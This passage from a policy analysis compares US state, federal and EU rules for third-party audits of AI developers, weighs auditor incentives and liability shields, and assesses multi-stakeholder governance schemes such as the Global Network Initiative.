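Only Illinois's attorney general can enforce the law, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones (Latham & Watkins, *Illinois joins growing state level effort to regulate frontier AI*, 2026). For a company at the revenue threshold, $1 million is 0.2% of a year's revenue, and it is a much smaller share for OpenAI or Anthropic. Companies may worry more about publicity, since they must publish a high-level summary of the audit's findings. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, but a late amendment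 delayed the audit requirement until 1 January 2028.

### Audit requirements that lawmakers removed

Illinois adopted an audit requirement after California and New York had dropped theirs. An earlier version of SB 53, California's 2025 law on frontier AI, would have required large developers to hire an auditor every year to check whether they followed their own safety protocols, but lawmakers removed that requirement before passing the bill. New York's legislature passed a similar requirement in the RAISE Act, but it was dropped during months of negotiations. According to the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, the industry heavily influenced those negotiations.

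California's SB 243, also from 2025, requires operators of companion chatbots to adopt a protocol for users who express suicidal thoughts. An earlier version would also have required regular outside audits and a free public summary of the results. The final law omits both requirements, so no auditor has to test whether a chatbot follows the protocol.

The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection suggests that the main obstacle was the lack of rules about who may audit AI and by what standards. It quotes a letter in which the California Chamber of Commerce and three technology trade groups called the AI auditing field "virtually non-existent". That description was fair, but the groups were opposing AB 1405, a bill to register AI auditors, and a profession is unlikely to develop if no one is required to hire its members or allowed to regulate them.

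### California starts with the auditors

On 9 September 2026 Governor Gavin Newsom signed AB 1405 and a companion bill, SB 813. Both bills regulate people who offer audits, so that later laws can rely on those audits, but neither requires any company to have one.

The final text of AB 1405, reproduced in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), requires California's Government Operations Agency to open a public registry of AI auditors by 1 January 2029. From that date, nobody may sell or conduct a "covered AI audit" without registering. A covered audit examines the internal controls, processes or systems that a company needs to comply with state law, so a journalist who tests a chatbot's answers from outside the company probably would not have to register.

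Registration is easier to get than a licence. An auditor submits its contact details, any certificates, a description of its services in up to 500 words, and its procedures, but does not have to pass an examination. The agency can remove an auditor that breaks the rules. Among other rules, auditors may not have a financial interest that would impair their independence, review their own work, or assign anyone who worked on the subject of the audit for the auditee in the previous 12 months. An earlier version of the law would also have barred auditors from joining the auditee for a year after the audit. The final law only bars them from seeking or accepting a job there during the audit, so someone could carry out a lenient audit and apply for a job as soon as it ends.

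Licensed accountants are exempt from the rules on independence and report contents if they follow their own profession's rules. This spares them duplicate regulation, but professional rules did not prevent PwC from clearing Facebook's privacy programme after Cambridge Analytica had misused users' data.

SB 813 creates a higher status, the independent verification organisation (IVO), for auditors that the state recognises as expert in assessing AI risks. The bill changed greatly in the legislature. A 2025 version relied on private "multistakeholder regulatory organizations", and a version from June 2026 would have had a seven-member commission write safety standards. The California Chamber of Commerce objected that no seven people could know enough about medicine, finance, infrastructure and every other field that uses AI.

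The final text, which GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) reproduces, does not create a commission. It requires the Government Operations Agency to publish the requirements for IVOs by 1 January 2028, with advice from working groups that include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. Each applicant proposes its own tests and measures. LegiScan's *CA SB813* (2026) records that the state senate passed an earlier version by 31 votes to 7 and accepted the final one by 39 to 0, apparently because some opponents found the weaker bill easier to support.

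Virginia's HB 797 requires a legislative commission to study the licensing of IVOs and recommend a law, according to the Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*. Legislators may consider a licensing bill in early 2027. The table compares the laws that already contain rules for audits.

| | New York City: Local Law 144 | Illinois: SB 315 | California: AB 1405 and SB 813 |
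|---|---|---|---|
| Auditee | Hiring and promotion software | Frontier developers with revenue above $500 million | None required; companies may volunteer |
| Criterion | Impact ratios, with no pass mark | The law's requirements, including the developer's own framework | State law, or the IVO's own measures |
| Auditor | An independent auditor | A third party that the developer hires | A registered auditor or a state-recognised IVO |
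| Access | Left open | All materials reasonably necessary | No right of access; auditors must report gaps |
| Publication | A summary of the results | A high-level summary | The auditor's details and methods, but not the audit reports |
| Consequence | Penalties from $500 for having no audit; none for a bad ratio | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million | Auditors can lose their status |
| Start | July 2023 | Audits from January 2028 | IVO requirements by January 2028; registry by January 2029 |

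### Two jobs in the FRONTIER Act

In July 2026 Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced a federal bill that addresses the main gap in the Illinois law. Under the House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), an auditor would assess whether a developer follows its safety framework, and an IVO would assess whether the framework is good enough. The sponsors' discussion draft, released in June, would have given both jobs to the IVO.

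| | Compliance auditor | IVO |
|---|---|---|
| Developers covered, by totals over three years | Revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion of AI spending | Revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion of AI spending |
| Question | Has the developer substantially followed its framework? | Do its framework, governance and safeguards reduce catastrophic risk enough? |
| Frequency | Every year | Continuous, with a report at least every six months |
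| Who may do the work | A competent third party with no financial interest in the developer, and the reverse | An organisation that the Commerce Department has licensed |
| First to receive the report | The developer | The developer and the government at the same time |

In the example of the two-day biological-weapons test, the auditor would confirm that the developer ran the test. The IVO could say that two days was too short and recommend a longer one. The developer would then have 14 days to describe its response, and the IVO would have another seven to say whether the response was adequate.

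The bill also deals with audit opinions that go out of date, and it connects findings to consequences faster than any audit law now in force in the United States. If the IVO concludes that a model has gained a dangerous ability and that an earlier favourable finding is no longer valid, it must send a new report within seven days. If it finds an imminent catastrophic risk, it must tell the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. The Secretary could suspend the model's development, release or internal use for up to 45 days, then issue a final order for 90 days and renew it if the danger remained. Violating such an order could cost $10 million a day.

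The standard for "good enough" is less convincing. Safeguards are acceptable if they ensure that a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the likelihood and size of each. Suppose a model is expected to bring $50 billion in benefits but has a 10% chance of causing a $100 billion disaster. The expected loss is $10 billion, so on a simple reading the safeguards pass, even if another $5 million of testing would halve the risk. The developer will also know most about the benefits and has a strong incentive to overestimate them. A better rule would also require any further safeguard whose cost is small compared with the risk it removes.

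The bill had not advanced by 10 September, according to MLex (2026), and President Trump still opposed federal legislation on the subject later that month. The bill will lapse if it does not pass before the current Congress ends in early January 2027. Its sponsors could then reintroduce it.

### Outside evaluators under the EU's AI Act

The EU's AI Act relies less on outside auditors than the EU's platform law does. Developers of general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk", broadly the most capable ones, must evaluate their models and test them with simulated attacks, but the Act does not require them to use outsiders for this. The European Commission can evaluate models itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

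The code of practice for general-purpose AI, which companies can sign to show that they comply with the Act, sets out more specific duties. Signatories agree to test their models for systemic risks and to have qualified independent evaluators test them too. They can skip the independent evaluation if the model is at least about as safe as one already assessed, or if they have made a proper effort to find a qualified evaluator and failed. After release, they must give some outside evaluators free access for further research, including to versions with few safeguards, and promise not to retaliate against good-faith testing.

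These duties concern tests of models. From 2028, Illinois will require an outsider to issue an opinion on whether a company follows its safety framework, but the code does not. Under the code, the developer sends its own report, with any findings from outside evaluators, to the Commission's AI Office, which can ask questions and start enforcement. Leaving the final judgement to a public regulator avoids a commercial verifier's conflict of interest, but the AI Office needs enough experts to make it. Companies can also decline to sign the code, as Meta did when the code was published in 2025, and try to show in another way that they comply.

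The EU AI Act requires outside checks for fewer of its "high-risk" systems than the label suggests. Hiring software is in this category, but its provider may assess its own compliance. New York City's law on hiring software has faults, but it does require an independent auditor to test it.

### Can a market of private verifiers stay strict?

Supporters of private verification point to the shortage of experts in government. A legislature may take years to agree on a test that new models make obsolete in months. Under the licensing schemes, lawmakers choose the outcome they want, and competing specialists develop ways to check it. Omidyar Network, a philanthropic organisation that supported SB 813, called this approach flexible and market-based. *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026*, from the Center for Democracy and Technology, warns that it is still very hard to build evaluations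 that reliably measure what assessors want to measure. This difficulty is a good reason not to write one particular test into law.

Verifiers may compete for customers by being lenient. In Gujarat, factories chose and paid their own auditors, who reported false readings despite being certified by the state. The FRONTIER Act lets the developer choose its IVO and lets each IVO propose its own methods. A developer could therefore choose the IVO with the most lenient methods as well as the most lenient staff.

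The bill has some good protections against this. The government must approve a verifier's methods before licensing it. It can also order a new assessment to reproduce an earlier finding, which resembles the back-checks that helped in Gujarat. A verifier must lose its licence if a model it verified turns out to lack adequate safeguards, unless the verifier had identified the problem and the developer failed to follow its advice.

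The threat of losing a licence after a disaster would be a weak deterrent on its own. For example, if being strict would lose a verifier a client worth $5 million a year in profit, while being lenient adds a 1% yearly chance of losing a licence worth $50 million, the expected cost of leniency is only $500,000 a year. Officials would also hesitate to revoke a licence if there were only two or three verifiers, because developers would then have almost nobody to hire. Frequent repeat assessments would deter leniency much better, since they can expose a careless verifier before anyone is harmed.

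In its June 2026 policy framework, which the California committee quotes, Anthropic suggests going further by using government or pooled funding, so that evaluators do not depend on any one developer. It also says evaluators should generally be free to publish anything that is not confidential. None of the state laws includes pooled funding, and the FRONTIER Act does not require it.

### Legal protection for verifiers and developers

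The FRONTIER Act would protect a licensed IVO from almost all lawsuits over catastrophes caused by models it assessed. A victim could sue only for death or serious injury, and would have to prove wilful misconduct, not just carelessness. The proof would have to be "clear and convincing evidence", a higher standard than in most civil cases.

There is a serious argument for limiting verifiers' liability. A firm that earns a few million dollars from an assessment could not pay for a disaster that caused billions in damage, and might not find an insurer. Without a limit, perhaps only reckless firms would apply. But financial auditors can face liability for false assurance, and the risk of a lawsuit encourages them to check their work. A cap of, say, several times the verifier's yearly fees would preserve that incentive without making every mistake ruinous.

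Liability shields, which give developers legal protection, are more dangerous. Early versions of SB 813 would have given developers a defence against some injury lawsuits if their models had been certified. Supporters argue that companies need a reward for volunteering for an audit. But a shield also makes a lenient audit opinion far more valuable, since it would protect the company's legal position as well as its reputation.

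The final version of SB 813 is much more modest. If someone sues over harm from an AI system, an audit done to a standard identified under the law is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. If a family sued over a son's death, for example, the developer could present a favourable audit, the family could answer that the auditor had tested only short conversations, and the jury would weigh both. This seems the right approach, because the audit's value in court then depends on its quality. The same rule could help the family if an audit had found the fault and the company had ignored it.

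### When federal law replaces state law

The FRONTIER Act would stop states from imposing their own duties on AI developers for transparency about catastrophic risk, outside audits of how they manage that risk, and incident reporting. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Trahan's office names California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 as the kind of laws the Act is meant to displace. California's registry and its voluntary IVO scheme would probably survive, because they place no duties on developers.

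OpenAI and Anthropic supported the new laws in Illinois and California, but MLex reports that they would prefer national standards. One set of rules would spare developers from repeating almost the same audit in several states and give the few qualified auditors more time for each audit. BSA, a software trade group, similarly objects that California's laws create a separate system while national and international standards are still developing. But Congress has passed nothing comparable to the state laws.

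Replacing Illinois's law would sacrifice little in the long run, because the federal compliance audit is nearly identical and the IVO would add a tougher one. The transition is a bigger problem, because the bill as drafted would displace state law at once but give developers a year to hire a compliance auditor. If it became law in July 2027, the Illinois audits due from January 2028 would never happen, and the federal ones might not begin until July 2028. The IVO audits could start even later, because a developer's deadline to hire an IVO begins only when the government licenses the first one able to take on the work. An administration that disliked the scheme could delay those audits indefinitely by licensing no IVOs. Congress could prevent both problems by leaving each state's audit law in force until the federal audits begin.

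States could still require other kinds of audit. The bill's limit on state audit laws applies only to catastrophic risks, which it defines as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. A state could therefore require an audit of how an assistant treats suicidal users, whether teenagers or adults. The bill also expressly preserves state laws that protect minors from AI systems, including laws on content that promotes self-harm.

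## Schemes that balance power among many stakeholders, and their critics

Under the FRONTIER Act, a developer would choose its own verifier and the government would decide who could serve as one, so either could try to bias the result. Multi-stakeholder schemes try to prevent this by sharing the power to set standards or judge compliance among companies, civil-society groups, experts, investors and sometimes governments.

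The case for sharing power is that each group has a different bias. Companies know their products but profit from leniency. Campaigners worry about harm but may care too little about what a remedy costs. Investors want to avoid scandals but also want fast growth. If a decision needs support from several of these groups, a company cannot get a favorable result just by hiring a friendly auditor, and a government cannot use an audit to punish a company it dislikes. The public also has more reason to believe a result that groups with opposing interests have agreed on.

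### A third party in the room

Companies and regulators often achieve more by cooperating than by fighting. When they trust each other, the company may report a fault early, and the regulator may let it fix the fault without a lawsuit. But this closeness can lead to capture, in which the regulator starts to serve the company it oversees. In their 1991 article *Tripartism*, the American legal scholar Ian Ayres and the Australian criminologist John Braithwaite point out that the usual protections against capture, such as rotating officials and limiting their discretion, also make cooperation harder.

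Ayres and Braithwaite proposed giving public-interest groups access to all the information the regulator has, a place in its negotiations with the company, and the same right to take the company to court. For example, a regulator might learn that an assistant fails in 5% of long conversations about suicide, and quietly give the developer a year to fix it. A mental-health charity with these powers would know the failure rate, could object during the negotiations, and could sue the developer if its objection were ignored. A regulator that expected this would be less likely to give the developer a year.

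They also concluded, to their surprise, that some capture is desirable. A regulator that overlooks late paperwork because the company promptly reports dangerous faults is bending the rules, but the public may be safer as a result. The charity should therefore try to stop only harmful deals.

A company could also capture the charity, perhaps with a donation. Ayres and Braithwaite wanted to guard against this by letting other groups compete for the charity's role. *Self‐interest and responsive regulation*, a critique of their work, argues that they underestimate the many subtle ways interest groups exert influence, and doubts that their proposals would serve the general welfare. This objection has some merit, because a rival can challenge the charity only if it notices that the charity has become too lenient with the company.

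Tripartism gives a third party a role alongside a regulator that already has legal powers, but voluntary schemes in the technology industry generally have no regulator. Campaigners can take part in these schemes, but they get only some of the information and, like the other members, cannot prosecute a company for breaking the rules.

### Governing an audit or replacing one

A multi-stakeholder body can govern an audit by writing the criteria, approving the auditors or judging the result, while someone still examines evidence from inside the company. Such a body can also take the place of an audit when companies join a forum, help write guidance and cite their membership as a sign of good conduct, even though nobody may have examined any evidence.

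The Global Network Initiative (GNI) is the best-established scheme for governing audits in the technology sector. Founded in 2008, it covers how companies respond when governments demand users' data, order content removed or restrict communications. It has 125 members, including companies, human-rights groups, academics and investors (Anjum, 2026, *GNI Releases 2025 Annual Report*). Member companies promise to follow GNI's principles on free expression and privacy, and an outside assessor examines each company every two to three years.

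The Global Network Initiative's *GNI Assessment Toolkit* (2024) sets out the procedure. GNI accredits and trains a pool of assessors, and each member company picks one and negotiates and pays the fee. The assessor reviews the company's policies and usually eight cases, such as its response to a government's demand for a user's messages. Members from outside the industry suggest difficult cases. The company and the assessor make the final choice, but the assessor must list and explain every rejection. The company may write the first draft of most of the report, which the assessor then checks.

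A task force of GNI members then reads the report and questions the company and the assessor. The review lasts at least an hour. The task force votes on whether the company is making a "good faith effort" to apply the principles "with improvement over time", and GNI's Board makes the final decision. Unlike an auditor under the EU's platform law, the assessor supplies evidence but does not decide whether the company meets the standard.

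The company does not hire the people who vote, so its fee has less influence on the verdict. Letting critics suggest cases is also valuable, because they can see in the report if the company refused one. When outsiders investigated the hacking incident at OpenAI, the agreed questions did not cover whether the company's safeguards had worked. A GNI company can also keep an awkward case out of its assessment, but not without the campaigners who suggested it finding out.

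The criterion is a more serious weakness, because a company with poor practices can meet it by trying sincerely and improving. In the 2021–2022 round, the Board found that all 11 companies met it. According to the Global Network Initiative's *GNI Releases Public Report on 2021/2022 Independent Company Assessments* (2023), the assessors interviewed 114 people and examined 88 cases, about ten people and eight cases per company. Eight cases can show how a company thinks about a hard request, but not how often it gets one wrong. Even if the eight cases were a random sample and the assessor found no fault in any, the true failure rate could be as high as 31%.

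If an assessor finds a compliance problem, the company must write and carry out a plan to correct it. The Board can also expel a company or place it under special review for at least 120 days, but it cannot impose fines.

### What the latest round made public

Six companies completed assessments in 2025: Google, Meta, Verizon, Zoom, the African mobile operator MTN, and the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia. Anjum (2026), in *Insights from the 2025 GNI Public Assessment Report*, describes recommendations that MTN simplify its human-rights handbook for non-expert regional staff, that Wikimedia write down standard procedures for answering governments, and that Zoom set up a human-rights team under a senior manager. This advice is sensible, but it covers procedures, and users cannot learn from it how often a company wrongly hands over their data.

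The information was also old when GNI published it in November 2026. Under the toolkit's timetable, the first assessments of MTN, Wikimedia and Zoom covered their conduct only up to June 2024.

The assessors' full reports stay confidential. GNI commits to publishing the Board's decision on each company and some general lessons, but each company can keep its own non-public information out of these publications. Each company must also publish its own account within six months, in any format. A company that announces its result early must avoid words such as "compliance" and "pass", which is a good precaution because the criterion is only about effort.

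Confidentiality limits what outsiders can contribute. Outsiders could challenge Meta's lenient definition of "frequently" because the EU's platform audits are public. If a GNI company used an equally lenient definition, campaigners on the task force might object, but outsiders would not know about it.

### Equal seats and unequal knowledge

Task force members do not see everything either. They read the report through a secure website and cannot download it. The assessor needs the company's permission to include non-public information in the report and may not reveal more when questioned. Campaigners who vote therefore know less than the assessor, who probably knows less than the company. The assessor must state whether the company gave enough access and whether anything it withheld materially affected the work, so voters can learn that information is missing but not what it is.

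The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a US digital-rights group that had helped write GNI's principles, left GNI in 2013 after Edward Snowden's leaks revealed that the US National Security Agency had secretly collected data from technology companies and weakened encryption. EFF said it had lost confidence that companies could speak freely about their own security, and that it could no longer sign joint statements with them. It also doubted that any audit, however independent, would uncover what governments did in secret.

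More seats for campaigners would not have solved this problem, and nor might an auditor with a right of access, if the law forbade the company to answer. EFF's departure is therefore better evidence of the limits of all private checks on state secrets than of a particular fault in balanced boards. EFF thought that GNI could still play an important role as a joint project.

A later departure, by the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights in 2016, was more damaging to GNI's design. Labowitz and Posner (2016), in *NYU Center for Business and Human Rights resigns its membership*, wrote that GNI lacked the staff, resources and shared vision it needed, and called for a credible and transparent way to evaluate companies. GNI has since revised its assessments, but outsiders still cannot read the reports.

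Members also have unequal financial resources. Under the Global Network Initiative's *Governance Charter*, companies pay dues that help fund the organisation, while other members pay nominal amounts. GNI also seeks money from foundations and governments. A large company can send lawyers who handle government requests full time, while a small campaign group may send one person who has read the reports alongside other work.

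Companies can also leave more easily than campaign groups can. If Google left, GNI would lose Google's dues and its influence over the company. GNI could look for a replacement for a departing campaign group, which would lose a rare chance to question companies in private. A well-known group can embarrass a scheme by resigning, as EFF did, but it can do this only once.

The Partnership on AI shows that even a majority of members may have little influence. Large technology companies, including Amazon, Google and Microsoft, formed it in 2016. By 2020 it had more than 100 members, and over half were non-profit, civic or human-rights groups, according to a news article that the blog abangtechco (2020) reposted. Access Now, an international digital-rights group, nevertheless resigned that October, writing that it had learned from the discussions but had found an "increasingly smaller role for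 civil society".

The partnership's director, Terah Lyons, replied that it worked closely with companies to change their behaviour. It had also taken some critical positions, such as opposing the use of algorithms to assess the risk of releasing defendants before trial. But VentureBeat's *Access Now resigns from Partnership on AI due to lack of change* notes that the partnership rarely disclosed which members had contributed to its policy papers. Outsiders therefore could not tell how much of the campaigners' advice the papers included. Campaigners also gain little from outnumbering the companies if no vote can bind a company to act.

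### A veto in the voting rules

Suppose a board of 20 people judges AI assistants, with ten seats for companies and ten for everyone else. A finding against a company needs a two-thirds majority, or 14 votes. If all ten outsiders vote against an assistant that often fails in long conversations about suicide, they still need four votes from companies, and companies whose own assistants have the same fault have a good reason to refuse.

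If the audited company has to abstain, the four votes must come from the other nine. If each of the nine has an independent 30% chance of voting against its competitor, the finding would pass only about 27% of the time, even with every outsider's support.

In general, if a board has N seats, companies hold c of them and a finding needs T votes, then:

> Company votes needed = T − (N − c), or zero if that is negative

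| Board | Votes needed | Company votes needed if everyone else agrees |
|---|---|---|
| 20 seats, 10 for companies; two-thirds majority | 14 | 4 |
| 20 seats, 10 for companies; simple majority | 11 | 1 |
| 20 seats, 6 for companies; two-thirds majority | 14 | 0 |
| GNI's task force: 12 seats, 6 for companies; two-thirds majority, including at least half of each group | 8 | 3 |

GNI's rules resemble the invented board's. *Filling the governance gap* notes that most multi-stakeholder schemes give each group the same number of seats, whereas GNI gives companies half. The other six seats on the task force belong to three campaign groups, two academics and one investor. A decision needs eight votes, so if these six agree, they need only two companies to join them. But half of each group must also agree, which raises the number of companies to three. GNI's Board also has an independent chair with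 a vote, but a finding there still needs three company votes.

A company in the Global Network Initiative cannot vote on its own assessment. But the initiative's *Board of Directors* page lists current directors from Meta, Google and Microsoft, so some of the largest companies judge one another. A director who judges another company harshly may expect the same treatment when their own company is assessed.

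The rule also protects the other groups, because GNI cannot clear a company without the votes of two of the three campaign groups, and the single investor can block any finding. A deadlock still favours the company, which remains a member because special review and expulsion need the same large majority.

A scheme could reverse this advantage without changing any seats. On the invented board, approval could lapse every two years unless 14 members voted to renew it. The ten companies would then have to persuade at least four outsiders, and any seven outsiders could withhold approval. Because outsiders might withhold it unfairly, they should have to publish their reasons.

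This arithmetic shows only what companies could do. GNI tries to decide by consensus, and its members may well vote on the evidence. But GNI does not promise to publish how they voted, so outsiders cannot check whether companies protect one another.

### Whoever convenes chooses the stakeholders

Somebody has to decide which groups take part and what each may do. A convenor could count a research institute that depends on donations from technology companies as civil society, and leave out a trade union.

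In September 2024, the European Commission opened the drafting of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI to nearly 1,000 participants, including companies, academics and campaign groups. Independent experts chaired four working groups and wrote the drafts. Participants could comment on each draft but not vote on it. The Commission published the final code in July 2025.

Developers of general-purpose models also had separate workshops with the chairs. Two groups that monitor lobbying, Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, complained in 2025 that this gave developers privileged access, while most other participants had little chance to speak in very large online meetings.

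The Commission had a reasonable case for treating developers differently, because they know which tests are practical and the code would achieve little if none of them signed it. But a few companies got time with the drafters that hundreds of other participants did not. The effect of this access on the text is harder to establish. Companies evidently did not get everything they wanted, since the final code included a duty to use independent evaluators, though with exceptions, and Meta refused to sign it. For future codes, the drafters could publish detailed minutes of such workshops and record which changes followed from them, so that other participants could respond.

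Under the 2025 version of California's SB 813, the state's attorney general would have designated several private "multistakeholder regulatory organizations" for renewable three-year terms. Each would have proposed its own plan for keeping AI risks acceptable and then certified models under that plan.

Even a perfectly balanced organisation would have been under pressure in this system, because developers could have taken their models to a more lenient one. The bill's proposed liability shield would have made this auditor shopping more tempting.

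### People outside the room

The people a scheme is supposed to protect seldom sit on its board. GNI promises in its charter to create a procedure for users' complaints, but until it does, it forwards complaints about a company to that company. For example, if a company gave a dissident's messages to the police in breach of GNI's principles, GNI would forward the dissident's complaint to the same company.

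Campaign groups can represent such people, sometimes very well. GNI's current directors include people from two African organisations and one Indian one, and seven of the 19 members that joined in 2025 are based outside Europe and North America. They may understand the danger to a dissident much better than an accountant in London would, but the dissident did not choose them and cannot remove them.

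A board for AI assistants would have the same difficulty. Teenagers who use chatbots have no organisation to represent them, and the groups that speak for children may disagree about whether they need more protection or more privacy. A scheme could select users and parents by lot, pay them and let them question the auditor. They would need help with the technical evidence, and whoever provided that help could influence them.

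### Blame that nobody carries

If an auditor clears a dangerous product, a regulator can withdraw its licence. It is harder to hold anyone responsible when a board of 20 clears the product, because each member can say that the others agreed. Political theorists call this the problem of many hands. A campaign group that voted in the company's favour may also hesitate to criticise the company later, because that would mean criticising its own decision.

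Publishing how each person voted, and why, would help. Supporters of a campaign group could then ask it why it had cleared a company, and a company's customers could ask it why it had protected a competitor. GNI already lets task force members attach signed statements to the file sent to the Board, but the public doesn't see that file. Publishing the statements, with confidential details removed, would at least let readers know that somebody had objected.

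### Forty schemes and a verdict of failure

The most sweeping criticism came from the Institute for Multi-Stakeholder Initiative Integrity, a non-profit that had studied such schemes for a decade. Its *Not Fit-for-Purpose* (2020) examined 40 of them. In all 40, several groups shared the governing body. Each scheme set international standards that affected human rights and had some way to assure the public that members followed those standards, such as monitoring or a complaints procedure.

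The researchers looked at what each scheme's standards covered, how it checked compliance, how it handled complaints and remedies, and what evidence there was of any effect on human rights. They concluded that the "grand experiment" had failed. The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Rethinking MSIs* quotes them as saying that such schemes are not effective at holding companies to account, protecting people from abuse or helping victims obtain a remedy. They added that the schemes can still be important places for learning, dialogue and building trust.

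A review this broad is good evidence about design. If a scheme gives victims no workable way to complain, for example, it can be predicted without an experiment that the scheme will seldom help them. The review is weaker evidence about effects, because a scheme's rules and records cannot show how its members would have behaved without it. The Gujarat experiment could measure effects because it compared similar factories under two systems. Some benefits are also hard to detect. If a company quietly refuses to hand over a journalist's messages, the journalist may never know that the government asked for them.

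MSI Integrity acted on its conclusion that multi-stakeholder schemes had failed, and announced that it would turn to promoting businesses whose workers and communities take part in governing them. The conclusion is more credible because the organisation had built its expertise on these schemes and had little to gain from declaring them a failure.

### Where the alternative is worse

"Time to bury MSIs? Not so fast", published in the Harvard Law School International Human Rights Clinic's *Rethinking MSIs* series as a reply to the report, observed that the COVID-19 pandemic and the Black Lives Matter movement had exposed fatal weaknesses in national and global governance. A voluntary scheme looks poor beside a strong regulator, but many people do not have such a regulator.

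A scheme can also operate across borders more easily than a law. A national auditor's power to demand documents usually ends at the border, while GNI's assessors can examine how one company treats requests from many governments. GNI can use work that the law already requires, since its toolkit includes guidance on counting independently checked compliance with regulations towards an assessment.

The case for such schemes is strongest when the government is the threat. A government that orders a network shutdown cannot credibly audit whether a telephone company protected free expression, and might use its audit powers to punish the company for resisting. In 2025 the Global Network Initiative (GNI) coordinated responses to state-ordered network disruptions in Gaza, Iran, Nepal and Tanzania. In July 2013, before EFF left, GNI joined technology companies and campaigners in a letter demanding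 that the US government be more open about surveillance (Global Network Initiative, 2013). Acting together probably gave each of them more protection than acting alone, although neither example shows that a government gave way.

AI companies could face similar demands. If a government ordered a developer to hand over dissidents' conversations with an assistant, a state-licensed verifier might be the wrong body to judge the developer's response.

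Multi-stakeholder schemes can also bring in expertise that an audit firm lacks. GNI now lets a company ask other members for advice on a difficult case, sometimes while the company is still dealing with it. A campaigner who knows a country's courts may suggest a way to challenge an order that the company's lawyers had missed. A company would be much less willing to discuss its doubts with an auditor whose report could lead to a fine. But the lack of that threat also makes the scheme weaker when the company has done something wrong.

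Finally, a voluntary scheme can start before legislators agree on a law, and it may make the law easier to follow. Anjum reports that Google built its compliance with the EU's platform rules into existing risk processes that GNI's principles had helped to shape, though this is GNI's own account of its influence. A voluntary scheme could also delay a law, because companies can cite it as a reason not to legislate. Lawmakers can reduce that risk by setting a date to review the scheme and decide whether to replace it.

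### What a board can decide and what it cannot

An auditor with an enforceable right of access can demand the logs, run the 3,000 self-harm conversations and report that 5% of the long ones failed, whether or not the directors welcome the result. A balanced board without that right sees only what the company allows, even if campaigners are given more seats.

But the auditor has no special authority to decide whether a 1% failure rate is tolerable, or how much of users' privacy the developer should sacrifice to detect more suicidal messages. People with different interests should argue about those questions, and a board lets them do so. A board with members from several countries may also notice that the auditor plans to test the assistant only in English.

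GNI's board votes after the assessor has reported, so companies help decide whether the evidence against another company is good enough. For AI assistants, it would be better for a board to set the threshold, choose the groups of users to test and appoint the auditor before anyone has seen a result. The auditor's opinion would not be put to a vote, and a regulator would decide on the penalty. Companies would still press for a lax threshold, but they would have to do so before they knew which of them would fail.

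That order relies on a regulator that the public can trust to impose the penalty. When a government is demanding users' messages or shutting down the network, a scheme like GNI may be the best check available, even though companies hold half the votes.
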